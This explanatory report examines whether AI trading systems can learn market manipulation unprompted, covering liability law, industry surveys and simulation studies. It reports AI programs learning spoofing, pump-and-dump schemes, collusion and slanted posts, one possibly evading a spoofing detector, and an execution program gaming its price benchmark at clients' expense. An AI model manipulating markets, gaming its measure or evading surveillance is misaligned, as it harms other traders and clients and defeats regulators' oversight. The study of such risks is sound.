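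Two Yale law professors, Ayres and Balkin (2024), reach a similar position with a different argument. They argue that AI programs have no intentions and that the law should therefore hold them to objective standards of behavior. In practice, the people and organizations that use AI would have to take reasonable care and reduce risks to a reasonable level. This duty would also cover the decision to use AI in the first place.

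### A spoof nobody asked for, under US law

A hypothetical case shows how far existing law already does this. Suppose a firm uses reinforcement learning to train a program to trade stock-index futures, with a reward and a choice of actions much like those in Byrd's simulation. Its developers expect it to behave like a market maker. They test it for profit and runaway order volumes, but nobody thinks to test it for spoofing. In live trading, the program learns the same pattern that Coscia's program was written to follow. The firm finds out from the exchange six weeks later.

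If this happens in Chicago, the obvious charge is spoofing under the Commodity Exchange Act, which requires intent to cancel the order before it trades. In its 2013 guidance on the ban, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) said that recklessness is not enough. The program's orders follow a sequence that ends in cancellation, but US law does not treat a program as a person capable of intent. A company's intent has to come from its people, and nobody at this firm knew what the program was doing, so a spoofing charge would probably fail. The charge would be much stronger if a compliance officer had flagged the pattern in the second week and the head of the desk had left the program running.

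A broader CFTC rule, Rule 180.1, bans manipulative schemes carried out "intentionally or recklessly". Conduct is reckless if it falls so far below ordinary care that it is hard to believe the person was unaware of what they were doing. A firm might meet that standard if its own researchers had warned about learned spoofing and it then skipped the test to save time, though perhaps not if it had never heard of the problem.

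The main anti-fraud provision for shares is Rule 10b-5, which requires scienter, a guilty state of mind. The Supreme Court held in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) that negligence is not enough, but federal appeals courts have accepted recklessness. Negligence is enough under some of the Securities Act's provisions on fraud in the sale of securities, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) might have a case over shares that the program sold with the help of fake buy orders.

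The firm could also face a charge of poor supervision. CFTC Rule 166.3 requires registered firms to supervise their business diligently, and the regulator does not have to prove that anyone meant to manipulate the market. But some firms that trade only their own money are not registered. Even where the rule applies, the finding would be poor supervision of the program, which is a different offense from spoofing. In the United States, then, the origin of the pattern can determine which law the firm has broken, and possibly whether it has broken any.

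### The same program in the European Union

The firm would have fewer defenses in Frankfurt, because the ban in the EU's Market Abuse Regulation does not depend on intent. Azzutti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, points out that the ban also applies whether or not the scheme made money. The firm could not defend itself by showing that each burst of fake orders lasted less than a second. The ban covers fixing a price at an artificial level as well as giving misleading signals, and in a 2011 case involving the trading firm IMC Securities, the EU's Court of Justice held that a price can be artificial however briefly it lasts.

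The regulation's list of manipulative behavior also explicitly includes orders placed through algorithmic or high-frequency trading that make it harder for others to identify genuine orders. A firm can defend itself by showing that it had legitimate reasons for its orders and that they followed a market practice the regulator accepts, but it is hard to imagine a regulator accepting decoys as a market practice.

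Intent can still matter. Azzutti notes that national laws differ and that Italy, for example, requires some fault even for an administrative penalty. He also thinks investigators usually have to consider why a trader acted, because honest and manipulative orders can look alike. With the invented program, they would find no human motive for the fake orders and would have to rely on the pattern of orders and its effects.

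Criminal liability is harder to establish. A separate EU directive requires member states to make serious, intentional manipulation a crime, with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. It also makes companies liable when poor supervision has allowed someone under their authority to commit the crime for the company's benefit. In the invented case, no person committed the crime, so the firm would probably face an administrative penalty but not prosecution.

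The firm also seems to have broken the EU's rules on testing. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, a firm has to test a trading algorithm in an environment separated from the live market before first using it and after every substantial update. The tests must check, among other things, that the algorithm behaves as intended and complies with the rules on market abuse. Once the algorithm is trading, the firm has to monitor its orders with automated surveillance. The invented firm never tested for spoofing and missed it for six weeks. A regulator could penalize those failures without finding out how the spoofing began.

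These duties suit a program that doesn't change after the firm tests it. A program that keeps learning changes a little with every trade, and it is unclear when many small changes add up to a substantial update. Azzutti suggests that the testing rules may discourage firms from using such programs. He also worries that firms will mostly test whether an algorithm would have made money on past data and pay too little attention to market abuse.

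### The same program in the United Kingdom

After leaving the EU, the UK kept its own version of the Market Abuse Regulation, including the definition of manipulation, so the FCA could fine the firm on much the same grounds. A criminal case would again be difficult, because under section 90 of the Financial Services Act 2012, creating a misleading impression of a market is a crime only if the person intended to create it.

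The UK also has detailed rules on managers' personal responsibility. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a firm has to assign each main area of its business to a named senior manager. If the firm breaks the rules in that area, the FCA can penalize the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The firm also has to certify every year that staff who approve trading algorithms are fit to do the job.

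This is slightly more lenient than Hall's position, because he made no exception for a careful manager. Under the legal duty, a manager who had tested the program for every known kind of manipulation, watched its orders closely and still been surprised might escape a personal penalty, though the firm could be fined anyway. In the invented case, the manager would have to explain why nobody had tested for spoofing, one of the best-known abuses in electronic trading.

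### Programmable, predictable and unpredictable harm

Gensler (2024) also treats how much a firm could have foreseen as central in *AI, Finance, Movies, and the Law*, a speech he gave at Yale while he chaired the SEC. He divided the harm AI can do into three kinds, a division he credited to a paper by Robin Feldman and the former SEC commissioner Kara Stein.

Programmable harm occurs when somebody optimizes an algorithm to manipulate or defraud the public. Gensler called this simply fraud. Predictable harm occurs when somebody deploys a model in knowing or reckless disregard of a foreseeable risk, or fails to act reasonably. The firm should have put guardrails around the model, tested it before use and kept monitoring it. Unpredictable harm is any other harm. Gensler left open how the law should deal with it and said that some of the answer would come from the courts.

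Programmable harm corresponds closely to programmed manipulation. Learned manipulation could be either predictable or unpredictable, depending on whether people could have foreseen it. Gensler did not accept that a system's ability to learn excuses the firm. He said that somebody who deploys a self-learning model knows it will change and still has a duty to build guardrails for that. He thought most opportunities for AI manipulation at the time were programmable or predictable.

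Spoofing that a program invents on its own is probably a foreseeable harm. Each published simulation in which a program learned to spoof makes it harder for a firm to claim that nobody could have predicted it. A harm can be foreseeable even if nobody at the firm foresaw it, so a real incident could meet all four conditions for a confirmed case of learned manipulation and still leave the firm liable.

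Gensler's account implies more protection than the statutes give. He asked whether the firm had acted reasonably, which is the test for negligence, but Rule 10b-5 and the ban on spoofing require more than negligence. The most important US rules would therefore not cover some predictable harm.

The Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act of 2023, a bill Gensler mentioned in a footnote, was meant to change this. It would have made anyone who deployed an AI model liable for everything the model did, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Gensler described this as essentially strict liability, meaning liability without fault, but the exception makes it look more like a negligence rule under which the firm has to prove it was careful. Congress did not pass the bill before the session ended in January 2025.

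### Proposals for reform

Several legal scholars want to make liability depend less on intent. *Reinforcement Learning, Algorithms, and Manipulation Law*, a 2021 draft by Barr and co-authors, proposes defining manipulation only by the effects of the trading, with no mental element, according to Azzutti's summary. This would be a large change in the United States but a smaller one in the EU, where the administrative offense already works roughly that way.

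Azzutti also wants a definition based on harm, because he finds the EU's wording too vague about how large a distortion has to be. If regulators could state the limit in numbers, a developer could program it in as a constraint. One version he discusses would treat trading as manipulative if it pushes a price in a way that no relevant information justifies. This would be hard to apply, because a pension fund that sells a large block of shares to raise cash may also push the price down without any news about the company, and without deceiving anyone.

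His proposals on liability have two levels:

- **Administrative penalties** would be strict. The firm would pay whether or not it was at fault, perhaps up to a cap, and could insure itself against the risk.
- **Criminal liability** would apply to serious cases and would require recklessness instead of intent. The firm would have to show that it had not been reckless.

Azzutti explains the criminal rule by imagining how firms might respond to an accusation. One firm reports the problem itself and cooperates. Another insists that it took every precaution, and has to produce the evidence. A third cannot explain what its program did, which Azzutti would treat as sufficient proof that the firm had used the technology recklessly.

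This goes too far. Nobody can fully explain the decisions of a large neural network, so a firm could be convicted because of the kind of model it used, even if it had tested the model thoroughly. Making a defendant disprove recklessness is also hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence. The case for strict administrative penalties is better, because regulators would not have to argue at length about what the developers knew, and the firm is usually in the best position to prevent the harm.

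In *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl concentrate on prevention. They argue that existing rules only partly cover the risks of AI trading. They want requirements for each stage of a system's life, before and after a firm starts using it, with stricter requirements for riskier methods. Current EU rules, by contrast, are largely the same whatever technology a firm uses. Under the proposed scheme, a program that learns from its own live orders could face tougher checks than one that only forecasts prices. Regulators would then have to know which programs learn, and how, before anything went wrong.

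### Why the origin still matters

Even if the firm always paid the fine, it would be worth finding out whether a spoof was programmed or learned, partly because the same fine affects the two differently.

Azzutti uses deterrence theory, which assumes that people break a rule when they expect to gain more than they lose. Suppose spoofing would earn a firm $1 million, regulators catch one spoofer in ten, and the fine is $20 million. The expected fine is $2 million, so a firm that chose to spoof would lose $1 million on average.

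A firm with a learning program decides how much to spend on preventing the program from learning to spoof, rather than whether to spoof. Suppose an extra test would cut the chance that the program learns to spoof from 5% to 1%. If the firm expects to lose $1 million when that happens, the test saves it $40,000 on average, and a firm that cares only about money will pay no more than that. If the spoofing would cost other traders $5 million, the test is worth $200,000 to them. A fine large enough to stop deliberate spoofing can therefore be too small to make firms take proper care with learning systems. Regulators could raise the fine or require the test, but they would first have to know that learned spoofing was a problem.

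A developer could also try to deter the program itself by subtracting the expected fine from its reward. Azzutti concludes that the current rules are too vague for anyone to calculate that fine. If the penalty depended on the chance of getting caught, the program might also learn to spoof only where surveillance was weak. For the same reason, Hall called for tests of whether a system was complying or merely evading detection.

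The right remedy also depends on how the spoofing originated. If a person ordered it, a regulator can ban that person and make the firm delete the instruction. If the program learned it, there is no instruction to delete, and retraining with the same reward could bring the behavior back. Restricting the program's actions, as Byrd did in one version, would be impractical because a real market maker has to post and cancel orders. The firm would have to change the reward or block the pattern otherwise. Azzutti doubts that ordering a firm to switch off its system would achieve much, because the firm could alter a few components and claim to have complied. Taking away the profits makes sense in either case, but it doesn't fix the program.

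The origin of the manipulation also affects whether other firms are likely to repeat it. Investigators learn mostly about one trader and his firm when he orders a spoof, but when a program learns to spoof, the cause may be a reward or training method that other firms also use. Gensler expected thousands of financial firms to build their applications on a handful of AI models. He worried about herding, but firms that shared a model could also share its tendency to manipulate. A regulator that treated the first learned case as ordinary spoofing would fine one firm and have no reason to warn the others.

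## How many live systems could learn to manipulate

Only a fairly unusual trading system could teach itself to spoof. It would have to choose its own orders, post them on both sides of the market and cancel them at will. Its training would have to include other traders' reactions to those orders, and its reward would have to rise when the others misread the book. The number of such systems now trading matters because, in the earlier calculation, a case was likely with 200 of them but not with 20. No regulator has published a count, but surveys give some idea of how far firms let AI act on its own, and a few firms have described what their systems can do.

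### What the October 2026 survey counted

The most recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the FCA and published on October 26. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms. Of these firms, 105 completed the full version, which had the detailed questions about AI agents.

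| What firms reported | Share | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Have deployed AI agents of some kind | 80% | 84 |
| Agents that support human decisions | 80% | 84 |
| Agents that carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Agents that need human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Agents with broad autonomy | 2% | 2 |
| Use agents for trades, payments or customer approvals, or plan to within a year | At most 9% | At most 9 |

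The categories overlap because one firm can run several kinds of agent. The last row is the most relevant to manipulation. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents for any one of those sensitive activities, and that figure includes plans for the coming year, so the number whose agents already execute trades is probably smaller. The two firms with broadly autonomous agents may not use them for trading. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) likewise reports that firms make only limited use of AI in autonomous trading and execution.

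The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the previous edition of the survey, also reported a figure of 2%, but that was the share of AI uses that firms described as fully autonomous. The new figure is a share of firms, and a large bank may have hundreds of uses, so the two numbers can't show whether autonomy has grown. The regulators also warned against comparing the editions directly, because different firms took part.

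All the answers are self-reported, and the regulators presented them as evidence about the firms that took part. An insurer with no trading desk counts as much as a firm that sends millions of orders a day. The share of market makers and other fast traders that let a system choose its own orders would be the useful figure for learned manipulation. The nine firms out of 105 could be a small minority of the trading firms in the sample or most of them.

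Some firms may not know what their systems contain. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of a Financial Times report on the survey, adds that only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' AI systems in depth. A fund that sends its orders through a broker's algorithm might not know whether the algorithm uses reinforcement learning to place them.

### What counts as an agent

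The results also depend on what firms understood by "agent". The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, reported in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That is about 58% of all firms, compared with 2% with broad autonomy in the UK survey. The two groups of firms probably differ, but definitions could explain much of the gap. The UK figure is at least 46% if acting within predefined rules counts as autonomy.

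An older trading system could easily go uncounted. In 2026, most people in finance use "agent" to mean a program built on a large language model that can use software tools. A bank that has used reinforcement learning to place share orders since 2017 may well classify that system as algorithmic trading and answer that it has no agents executing trades. But the Bank of England's 2025 definition of agentic AI included any system that takes autonomous action towards a goal, learns from feedback and adapts to a changing environment. This definition was broad enough to cover the bank's system, so two banks with the same system could reasonably have given different answers.

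Surveys outside the UK are even less specific. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), covers the whole industry and AI ranging from conventional machine learning to agents. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services*, four in five firms were deploying AI at some level.

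*An eye on AI in financial services*, the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of a global survey, reports that more than half of financial firms were experimenting with AI agents and about 21% had moved past the pilot stage. Burges Salmon thinks most of that 21% are financial technology companies using specialized products for well-defined, repeatable tasks. A system that checks loan applications, for example, places no orders, so it can't spoof.

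### What trading firms use machine learning for

Regulators who have spoken to trading firms provide more useful evidence. In 2023, the Dutch regulator, the AFM, published a study of the proprietary trading firms it supervises, which trade with their own money. Amsterdam is home to several of the world's largest market makers. The AFM found that these firms used machine learning in 80% to 100% of their trading algorithms, mainly to predict prices. Machine learning was thus close to universal among some of Europe's fastest traders, but mostly in a form that is unlikely to learn manipulation.

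In an April 2025 report on AI, the Bank of England reached a similar conclusion from talks with market contacts. It reported that principal (or proprietary) trading firms and rule-based hedge funds had moved over several decades from simple statistical models to decision trees and neural networks, and had built most of the models themselves. A typical strategy started from a price forecast. Further layers then applied risk limits and a view of how long to hold the position.

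A forecasting model usually learns by minimizing its mean squared error:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (forecast price − actual price)²

Here n is the number of past prices in the training data. The model's trades can't change those prices, so it can't learn manipulation from them, as in Mizuta's test without price impact.

The Bank found that firms which used neural networks and similar techniques ran them "largely as rules-based systems with human-in-the-loop". A footnote defines "human-in-the-loop" only as building AI systems with human input, which could describe nearly any trading system. It doesn't mean that a person approves each order, which nobody could do at the speed of Coscia's program. The reference to rules is better evidence against learned manipulation. If a person wrote the rules that turn a forecast into orders, the model cannot invent a new pattern of orders.

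Firms were also experimenting with neural networks that could trade with minimal human involvement. According to the Bank, trading is much harder than forecasting because the model must choose when and how much to trade, and adapt as other traders react. It needs far more data, and good data are scarce in many markets. When conditions change, it may behave unexpectedly and lose a lot of money. The Bank also warned that such a model might not follow the rules on market abuse. The obstacles to using one are mostly commercial, so firms may overcome them if the profits look large enough.

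That box is now more than a year and a half old, and AI has improved a great deal since. Breeden (2026) gives a more recent official view in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, her April 1 letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee. She wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI, "such as generative or agentic AI", in a way that would pose a systemic risk. She expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly, because firms intended to use more of it. The Financial Policy Committee had asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

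Breeden's statement, like Hall's to the same committee, covers only systemic risk. It could be true even if firms were running many small reinforcement-learning programs, which they might not describe as generative or agentic. Breeden also wrote that the Bank occasionally meets market participants to learn about firms it does not regulate, so what officials know about those firms depends partly on what market participants choose to tell them.

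### Deciding what to buy and deciding how

The large institutions say much the same in public. The Financial Times reported in November 2026, according to 凤凰网, that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not let AI make trading decisions by itself. According to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*, some Citadel investment teams have built AI versions of themselves that do research independently. But Citadel encourages its fundamental investment teams, which study companies rather than price patterns, to use AI to test ideas and prepare for meetings rather than let it form an investment case on its own.

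Traders don't expect this to change soon, according to *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026). They cited the risk of a rogue agent and the value of human relationships. They should know what their own desks use, but they also have an interest in believing they are hard to replace.

These statements are mostly about what to buy or sell, but spoofing depends on how orders are placed. A portfolio manager may decide to sell 500,000 shares and leave the rest to an execution algorithm, which splits the sale into small orders and chooses the timing and price of each. A bank can therefore truthfully say that people make its trading decisions even if a learning system places every order. JPMorgan, one of the banks in the Financial Times report, has used such a system for years.

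### Bank systems that learn to execute orders

In 2017, JPMorgan began using LOXM, its learning execution system for European shares, to carry out clients' orders quickly and at good prices. The bank trained it on a very large number of past trades, real and simulated. In 2018, JPMorgan researchers described the bank's second-generation reinforcement-learning engine for placing limit orders. They had trained separate short-term policies for trading immediately and for posting an order and waiting, and longer-term policies that learned to combine them. The engine could choose only from a restricted set of actions.

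RBC Capital Markets, part of the Royal Bank of Canada, introduced Aiden in 2020. It built the system with Borealis AI, the bank's research institute, using deep reinforcement learning, which means reinforcement learning with a neural network. The first version aimed to match or beat the volume-weighted average price, or VWAP, over the period of the order:

VWAP = Σ (price × quantity) / Σ quantity

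The sums run over all trades in the market. Suppose a program sells 100,000 shares for a client at an average price of $49.98 while the market's VWAP is $50.00. The client receives $2,000 less than it would have at the VWAP. A program rewarded for reducing this shortfall learns when to wait for a buyer and when to accept the best bid.

Neither bank has published a complete list of the actions its system can take. Both systems evidently have to post orders, and they can probably cancel them too, since an execution algorithm that couldn't cancel an order when the price moved would serve its clients badly. But a program working on a sale normally places only sell orders, and Coscia's method required large fake orders on the opposite side from the trade he wanted. A program limited to sell orders could still mislead other traders by posting too many of them, but that would push down the price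 its client was trying to get.

This protection depends on how the bank sets up the program. If a bank let one system handle many clients' orders together and rewarded it for the combined result, the system might have both buy and sell orders available, and fake pressure created for one client could help another. Neither bank has published anything suggesting that it does this.

An execution program could learn other bad habits more easily, because its own trades are part of the benchmark. If it accounts for a fraction f of all the trading, sells at an average price P, and everyone else trades at an average of M, its measured shortfall per share is:

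VWAP − P = (1 − f)(M − P)

Suppose that other traders average $50.00 a share and the program gets $49.90. If the program does 10% of the trading, it appears to fall short by 9 cents a share. If it does 60%, the apparent shortfall is only 4 cents, although the client receives the same price. A program trained on this measure could therefore learn to trade too heavily. That would cheat the client without necessarily deceiving the market, since every trade would be real. Brokers commonly limit an algorithm's share of trading, which also limits how far it could exploit the measure.

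Both systems are closer to being able to learn manipulation than a price forecaster is. They choose orders, and a bank's records of its past orders show how the market reacted to them, which is the kind of information Mizuta's program needed. But they can't do the usual kind of spoofing when they execute an ordinary client order.

### Nasdaq's order type

Nasdaq uses reinforcement learning in a version of its Midpoint Extended Life Order that the SEC approved in September 2023. The order trades halfway between the best bid and the best offer, stays hidden from other traders, and has to wait briefly before it can trade. The wait helps patient investors avoid fast traders who have already seen the price starting to move. It used to be fixed at ten milliseconds. In the new version, a learning system examines more than 140 data points and can adjust the wait for each stock every 30 seconds. The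 aim is to complete more trades without exposing investors to bad prices.

The learning system can't spoof, however long it trains, because it controls only the length of the wait. It doesn't decide whether to buy or sell, at what price or in what quantity, and it can't cancel an investor's order. The orders are also hidden, so they can't mislead anyone reading the order book.

That makes it a poor example of the danger, although it is probably the best-documented use of reinforcement learning in a live stock market. A regulator might approve such a system because anyone can check the list of actions and see that it contains nothing to abuse.

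### The systems that would fit

If a firm trained a market-making program by reinforcement learning on the results of its own live orders, the program could meet every condition for learning to spoof, because market makers routinely post and cancel orders on both sides of the book.

No firm has publicly confirmed running a program that fully fits this description. Trading firms have little reason to publish their methods, so the lack of confirmation is only weak evidence that no such program exists. The Bank's account suggests that in early 2025 such programs were mostly experiments. An experiment can still involve live orders, because firms often test a promising strategy with a small amount of money first.

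Not all of these firms would have a system able to learn spoofing. Many market makers have strict inventory limits, which made spoofing less attractive in Cartea and colleagues' model. A firm might also train its program only on recorded prices, or let it choose how wide a spread to quote while ordinary code handles the orders. If the program must always post a bid and an offer of equal size, it cannot deliberately unbalance the order book.

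For a rough UK estimate based on the survey, suppose that nine firms each ran one suitable system and that each system had a 1% chance of having learned to manipulate, as in the earlier example. The chance of at least one case would be 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 9%. Nine may be much too high, because many of the agents that firms had in mind probably run on language models and never train on trading profits. It may also be too low, because the survey could have missed older learning systems and covers only UK firms that responded.

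China is one of the larger gaps in the data. Caixin Global's *Trading by Algorithm* (2025) puts the assets of the country's quantitative funds, which trade using mathematical models, at about 1.4 trillion yuan, and says nearly 30% of strategies incorporate AI. Like most such figures, that percentage doesn't separate AI that forecasts prices from AI that places orders.

Many thousands of live trading algorithms plausibly use machine learning, but the number able to learn spoofing is probably far smaller and could be close to zero. A few such systems at large market makers would be enough to make learned manipulation a serious possibility, and public evidence can't rule them out.

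### Language models with real money

Language models could learn to manipulate differently from reinforcement-learning programs, which have to discover that fake orders move prices. A language model has probably been trained on descriptions of spoofing, including court cases that set out each step. If it were told to make money and could post and cancel orders, it could try spoofing without any data on how its own orders affect prices. This could still count as learned manipulation if nobody had asked for or expected it, because the model would have learned the method in training.

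In October 2025, the start-up Nof1 tested how such models trade by giving six of them $10,000 each in a contest called Alpha Arena. They traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow a price and never expire, on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid. Every few minutes, a program sent each model recent prices and the state of its account. The model could bet on the price rising or falling, close an existing position or do nothing. It also chose the size of each position and how much to borrow.

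By the end of the contest in early November, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had gained about 22% and OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost about 63%. There is no documented case of manipulation from the contest. Spoofing was practically impossible because the models could not fill the order book with orders they meant to cancel, and a $10,000 account is tiny compared with the volume of bitcoin trading. Nof1 also did not retrain the models on their gains and losses during the contest, so they could not learn from a trick that worked.

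Other contests followed, including RockAlpha, run by the brokerage RockFlow, in which a ByteDance model briefly led in early November 2025, according to Caixin Global. News Anarchist's *Wall Street keeps testing AI traders but most are still underperforming* (2026) reports Flat Circle's analysis of 11 public AI trading competitions. Every competition had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, blamed poor timing, badly sized positions and too much trading. These results are weak evidence about today's much stronger models, and the organizers measured profit rather than looking for manipulation.

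A language model that answers every few minutes, or even every few seconds, would also be too slow to copy Coscia's program. But it could attempt slower schemes, such as pushing up the price of a thinly traded asset over an afternoon. It could also write a fast program to do the spoofing.

DIGIT reports that coding agents were among the most widely deployed kinds of agent in the UK survey. Suppose a trader asks one for a profitable market-making strategy, the agent tests hundreds of versions in a simulator, and the best version misleads other traders with orders it usually cancels before they trade. The finished program might not learn once it is live, and the firm could truthfully say that no AI agent executes its trades. Yet an automated process would have produced the manipulation without anyone asking for it. A person could at least read the code before it went live.

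### Crypto and prediction markets

Small traders can run bots like these with few of the checks that a bank imposes. Crypto exchanges let customers connect their own programs, and so do prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. EU law requires investment firms to test their programs and appoint a responsible manager, but a hobbyist with a few thousand dollars doesn't have to do either. Many of the assets are also thinly traded, so even a small order can move the price. If a language model or a simple reinforcement-learning bot has already manipulated a live market unprompted, it may well have been run by a small trader on one of these markets, and no survey of financial firms would have counted it.

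One early case shows how an AI system can move a market without placing an order. In October 2024, Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on the social network X, began promoting GOAT, a new cryptocurrency that someone else had created. The total value of the coins passed $1 billion the following month. This falls well short of a confirmed case of learned manipulation, although the promotion looks a little like a pump-and-dump. Truth Terminal's developer, Andy Ayrey, reviewed its posts, its followers knew that it was an AI, and nobody had trained it to profit from the price.

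Ordinary manipulation is common in these markets. In November 2025, researchers at Columbia University estimated that about a quarter of trading volume over roughly three years on Polymarket, a large prediction market, showed signs of wash trading, in which people trade with themselves to make a market look busier. Wash trading takes only a simple script and a second account, and the researchers did not attribute it to learning systems. No one has documented a crypto or prediction-market bot that learned to manipulate prices without its owner intending it.

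Hyperliquid records orders and cancellations publicly, so outsiders can look for spoofing there in a way they can't on most stock exchanges. But they can't tell from order records alone whether a program learned its strategy.

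## Whether simulation results carry over to real markets

A trading system capable of spoofing will learn to do so only if spoofing earns more than honest trading during training. Spoofing is very profitable in several simulated markets, but the researchers who built those markets decided how the other traders would respond to fake orders. Real traders may respond less or learn to stop responding.

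### What each simulation produced

Only some of the simulations that people cite as evidence of learned spoofing involve spoofing. Several produced a pump-and-dump instead, and the most widely reported one produced only collusion. In a newer study, *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) let a trading program control a language model that wrote social media posts. Dou (2026) summarizes another newer study, the later of his two with Goldstein and Ji, in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*. In that study, trading programs plan ahead.

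| Simulation | What emerged | What made it profitable |
|---|---|---|
| Martínez-Miranda and colleagues | Spoofing, picked from a menu that included it | A rule that fake orders attract trading partners |
| Byrd, on spoofing | Spoofing | Ten fast traders that predict prices from the order book |
| Cartea and colleagues | Spoofing | Traders whose orders depend on the tilt of the book |
| Mizuta | Pump-and-dump | Traders that follow trends |
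| Tsaknaki and colleagues | Pump-and-dump | A formula in which many small purchases move the price more than one large sale |
| Byrd, on social media | Slanted posts, possibly a pump-and-dump | One trader that acts on the posts |
| Dou | Coordinated pump-and-dump | Traders that buy when prices rise |
| Wellman's group | Pushing a benchmark price | Outside contracts that pay according to the benchmark |
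| *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* | Collusion only | Rivals that also hold back |

Martínez-Miranda and colleagues used the simplest market. Their trader crosses a small grid towards an investment target by buying and selling two contracts, and loses one point for each step. One square is blocked, which represents a contract that nobody will trade at the current price. A manipulative order moves the block out of the way. From one starting square, the spoofer reaches the target in two steps while an honest trader needs four, so spoofing is the best choice when there is no fine. A fine of 4.53 points for each manipulative action was enough to change that. The researchers chose a grid on which manipulation could be the best strategy, and acknowledged that on others it might not be.

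In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd simulated a full order book. Of the other traders, 500 placed random orders around a private valuation, 500 traded when the price strayed from their valuation, and ten fast traders predicted price moves from the book. His program trained for ten simulated days and then traded for ten more. The version that could not cancel orders made an average of $405 a day. The full version made $61,764 with passive orders of 2,500 shares. With smaller orders, the average rose to a peak of about $121,000 at 1,500 shares, then fell to about $23,600 at 750.

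To judge whether this was spoofing, Byrd used a neural network detector that he had trained on the orders of a spoofer he wrote by hand. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learning program's orders scored 0.755 on average, compared with 0.842 for a hand-written spoofing policy and practically zero for the version that couldn't cancel orders. This is good evidence that the program had learned to spoof and not just to trade more actively.

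Byrd also used the detector to steer two versions away from spoofing during training. The detector scored them below 0.08, and they still made about $20,000 a day, so he concluded that they had learned to profit without spoofing. This seems doubtful, because the traders that read the order book lost about $85,000 a day each to these versions, compared with under $2,000 in the market with the version that couldn't cancel orders. The programs may have kept misleading those traders in ways the detector did not recognize.

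### Posts, bubbles and collusion

In his social media experiment, Byrd replayed five days of real Nasdaq orders in nine securities through a simulated exchange and added two artificial traders. The sentiment trader read a feed of posts about once a minute and bought or sold according to their tone. The learning trader acted twice as often. Each time, it chose how much to trade and picked a number between −1 and 1, which Byrd turned into an instruction to a language model about how positive a post to write. The learning trader's reward was the change in its portfolio's value, and it had no information about what the number did.

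The program made an average of $803 a day when it could post, about 50% more than the $533 it made when it could not, and the sentiment trader lost an additional 14%. Byrd concluded that the program had learned to influence prices through its posts.

The $270 gain is uncertain. Profit fell in two of the nine securities, and results varied enormously between runs. If the 180 runs of each version are treated as independent, the gain has a standard error of about $197, so it could easily be chance. Comparing matching days might be more precise. Byrd also measured the profits on the same stretch of data that the program had trained on.

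Tsaknaki and colleagues gave their program 21 steps in which to buy and sell, and required it to finish with no holdings. After 500 practice rounds, it bought for 20 steps and sold everything in the last. Their published reward formula adds the value of each purchase instead of subtracting it, so it rewarded buying even if the program had learned nothing about price impact. When the researchers reversed the sign, the program kept selling instead. Both patterns are profitable manipulations in their model, but the program may not have adopted them because it had learned that moving the price is profitable.

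When trend-following was strong, the planning programs that Dou describes learned to create bubbles together and sell to trend-followers. This is harder to coordinate than ordinary collusion because each program does best by selling before the others once a bubble is large, and the others have little means of punishing a program that backs out before a bubble forms. The programs managed it without communicating, and they didn't need fake orders.

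The programs in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* could not have spoofed, because their simulated market had no order book and no orders to cancel. In each round, they knew the true value of an asset and chose only how much to trade, and a market maker then set a single price based on the total. The programs earned extra profit by trading less on what they knew, which kept the price from moving against them.

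Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, also put language models into experimental markets and found that they could make price bubbles considerably larger or smaller by changing the agents' prompts. This is not evidence of manipulation, because bubbles can form without anyone trying to deceive others.

### Why a fake order earns nothing in a replay

A program trained on a replay of recorded market data would give up spoofing, because the recorded traders can't react to its fake orders. The same program might learn to spoof if it were trained against traders who respond to its orders.

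Suppose a program holds 1,000 shares and the best bid is $50.00. It can sell at once for $50,000, or it can first post a decoy bid for 5,000 shares at $49.99, wait ten seconds, sell at the best bid at that point, and cancel the decoy. The two messages that post and cancel the decoy cost 2 cents. There is a 2% chance that somebody sells to the decoy before the program cancels it. That tends to happen when the price is falling, so assume the program then loses 4 cents a share on 5,000 shares, or $200. This risk costs $4 on average.

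In a replay, the recorded traders do what they did on the day, whether or not the decoy is there. Over ten seconds the price is about as likely to rise as to fall, so waiting gains nothing on average. Using the decoy loses $4.02, so a program that learns from reward will stop using it.

Now put the program in a simulator whose other traders read the book. If they raise the best bid by 2 cents half the time, the average rise is 1 cent, which is worth $10 on 1,000 shares. With an average rise of r cents, the value of the decoy in dollars is:

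10r − 4.02

At r = 1 the decoy earns $5.98, and the program learns to spoof. The break-even point is a rise of about 0.4 cents. The program, its reward and its list of actions are the same in both markets, and only the other traders differ.

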